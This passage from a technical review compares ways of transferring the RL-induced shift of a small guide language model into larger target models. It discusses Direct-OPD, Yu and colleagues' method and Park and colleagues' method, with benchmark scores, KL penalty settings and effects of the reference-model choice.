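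With the 1.7B guide, the gain shrank as the target grew, from 16.1 points at 1.7B to 13.7 at 4B and 9.8 at 8B. The 8B target finished below the 4B target even though the two started almost level, so its smaller gain wasn't simply due to having less room to improve. In the decoding experiments, small guides also closed less of the gap for larger models. The 4B guide raised the 4B and 8B targets equally, but the 8B target is only twice the guide's size.

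A larger guide didn't help the smallest target much. The 1.7B model reached 25.0 with a 1.7B guide and 26.5 with a 4B guide, which suggests that its own capacity was the limit here.

Qwen2.5 models, from the previous generation, learned almost nothing from a shift between two Qwen3 models. Qwen2.5 7B lost nearly all of its already limited mathematical ability, and the same kind of transfer lowered its code score from 29.2 to 22.8. Lack of training alone doesn't explain the failure, because Qwen2.5-Math 7B improved on its training problems while its score on new problems stayed near zero.

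Replacing the Qwen3 reference with Qwen2.5 3B turned these losses into gains of 2.3 to 6.7 points. The recovery was partial, though Wu and colleagues describe the change as rescuing the transfer. The targets still scored below 10, while their guide scored 44.7.

A reference from the target's own generation may work better because the two models make similar predictions. If they were the same model, training would teach the target to copy the guide. A Qwen2.5 target with Qwen2.5 3B as its reference is close to that case. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 3B was also the best reference for the Qwen3 8B target, even though its predictions were the least similar to that target's of any reference.

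The same shifts could still work at decoding time despite these failures. In training, the large model has to turn the signal into lasting changes that carry over to new problems, while guidance only adds the shift to its logits. Hayase and colleagues' cross-family guidance worked well on school mathematics without any such learning.

### Targets that start ahead of the guide

The Direct-OPD experiments test capping better because some of the targets were much stronger than the guide. The guide was JustRL 1.5B, which was made by training the untuned guide, R1-Distill 1.5B, with RL. Scores are the percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts at each problem.

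| Model | AIME 2024 before | After | AIME 2025 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide, from its own RL | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Training on the change in the guide's predictions improved every target model, including Qwen3 4B, which started 21 points above the guide on AIME 2024. Ordinary distillation from the same guide lowered R1-Distill 7B's score from 56.7 to about 50, close to the guide's own 51.3. A stronger model can therefore get worse when trained to match a weaker model's predictions, even if training on the change in those predictions improves it.

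The gains were much smaller than the guide's own gain of 22.8 points on AIME 2024. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 72.5 can't improve by that much. The larger models had probably also learned some of what RL taught the guide. ThinkLogit's decoding-time test with DeepScaleR also showed a small gain for a large model that already reasoned well.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* compares the transfer with training the larger model directly, which Wu and colleagues' study does not. The researchers ran RL on R1-Distill 1.5B, stopped at several points and transferred each shift into the 7B model. For the same number of RL steps, the 7B model generally did better with the transferred shift than with direct RL. The small model's run of 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on 32 processors, compared with 320 hours for the 7B model,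 and the transfer added about four hours on eight processors. In another test, a shift from Qwen3 1.7B brought Qwen3 4B to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score as direct RL.

Comparing the models after the same number of training steps favours the one that takes less compute to train if the 7B model learns more slowly but would eventually improve more. Even so, these results look better than those from steering at decoding time, where Ouyang and colleagues' 1.5B guide closed only 43% of the gap for a 7B model. The models and tests differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

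### How strong the signal should be

No single strength worked best in the Direct-OPD experiments. The fixed KL penalties ranged from 0.8 to 2 across pairs of guide and target, equivalent to α from 1.25 down to 0.5. The right value is hard to know in advance because the size of the shift depends on how heavily the guide's training penalised drift, which nobody can recover from the two small models alone.

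A weak penalty lets the target drift into text to which both small models assign very low probability, where the ratio between their probabilities is mostly noise. A strong penalty stops the target from following the shift at all. The researchers therefore adjusted the penalty during training, raising it by 1% when the average shift on the target's answers was positive and lowering it by 1% when that average was negative. A higher average shift didn't reliably mean better test scores.

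Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied α. At low values, the target did worse than with ordinary distillation. Scores rose as α increased, but on most tests they fell again at high values. Their main experiments used an α of 1 for mathematics and 0.75 for code.

The amount of each answer used for training also mattered. After 40 updates, Qwen3 1.7B averaged 48.8 on the two AIME sets when trained on about the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, but 45.6 when trained on about 6,000. This is probably because the small models become less reliable late in a long solution, where the text no longer resembles what they would generate. Training on short openings still changed the target's behaviour for about 16,000 tokens.

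For long reasoning, training may have an important advantage over steering at decoding time. Ordinary guidance applies the small model's shift to the whole answer, including the late parts, where the shift may be mostly noise. Training can use the more reliable early part and rely on the target model to continue the behavior without guidance.

### Whether a shift has a ceiling of its own

Yu and colleagues argue that the weak model's performance doesn't limit their method because it uses only the difference between the small models. In their main experiment, Qwen3 8B learned from the shift of a 4B guide. On mathematics, its score rose from 17.0 to 51.8, above the guide's 48.8, while ordinary distillation reached 46.5. On code, its score rose from 57.6 to 60.9, just below the guide's 61.5.

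They also checked whether training on mathematics damaged other abilities. The target's score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, rose from 38.9 to 56.5, above the guide's 51.8. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, rose from 26.3 to 27.0, while ordinary distillation lowered it to 25.9. The IFBench differences are small, but there is no sign that the transfer reduced the larger model's general ability.

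Park and colleagues object that a shift contains only the improvements that the weak model made. A target trained to match the shift can outscore the guide, but it stops improving once it has learned the shift, even if a larger model could have found better solutions. The two groups are partly arguing about different limits. Yu and colleagues' results show that the target can score higher than the guide, but they don't show that it can score as high as it would with direct training.

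Park and colleagues instead train the target with ordinary RL and use the tuning shift to speed up learning, without letting it determine where learning ends. The target answers questions, a program checks the answers, and this produces an update to the target's predictions. The method multiplies the part of the update that lies along the tuning shift by 1.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. If an update has a component of 2 along the shift and 3 in other directions, these become 3 and 3. If the checked answers produce an update against the shift, a component of −2 becomes −3.

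The comparison used 4B guide models and 8B target models. Knights & Knaves consists of logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth.

| Model or method | AIME 2024 | Knights & Knaves | String manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B guide alone | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| 8B before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| RL alone | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary distillation | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
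| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |

The scores for trained models are averages over five points during training, so they depend on how fast a model learns as well as on its final result. Direct-OPD's averages are below the guide's, but its final scores could be higher. Although the Direct-OPD researchers had found that the best setting depends on the models, Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers. Their own method also learns from checked answers, unlike the other two shift-based methods. The table therefore doesn't show whether matching a shift imposes a ceiling. Yu and colleagues' method still averaged higher than the guide on all three tests.

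A separate test gives better evidence that a weak guide can help without capping the target's performance. Park and colleagues used a guide that solved only 29% of Knights & Knaves puzzles, and their method quickly raised the 8B target's accuracy to about 88%. Signal strength mattered less than in the other methods. Every positive multiplier improved on RL alone, and increasing it beyond 1.5 changed little.

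The choice of reference still mattered, because a shift can include changes unrelated to ability. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, RL had made the 4B guide's answers much shorter, so the shift pushed the target strongly towards short answers. The target improved quickly but stalled at 52.5%, below the score from RL alone. Park and colleagues then replaced the untuned reference with a checkpoint from step 30 of the guide's training, after most of the shortening had already happened. With the same guide and this new reference, the target reached 89.5%.
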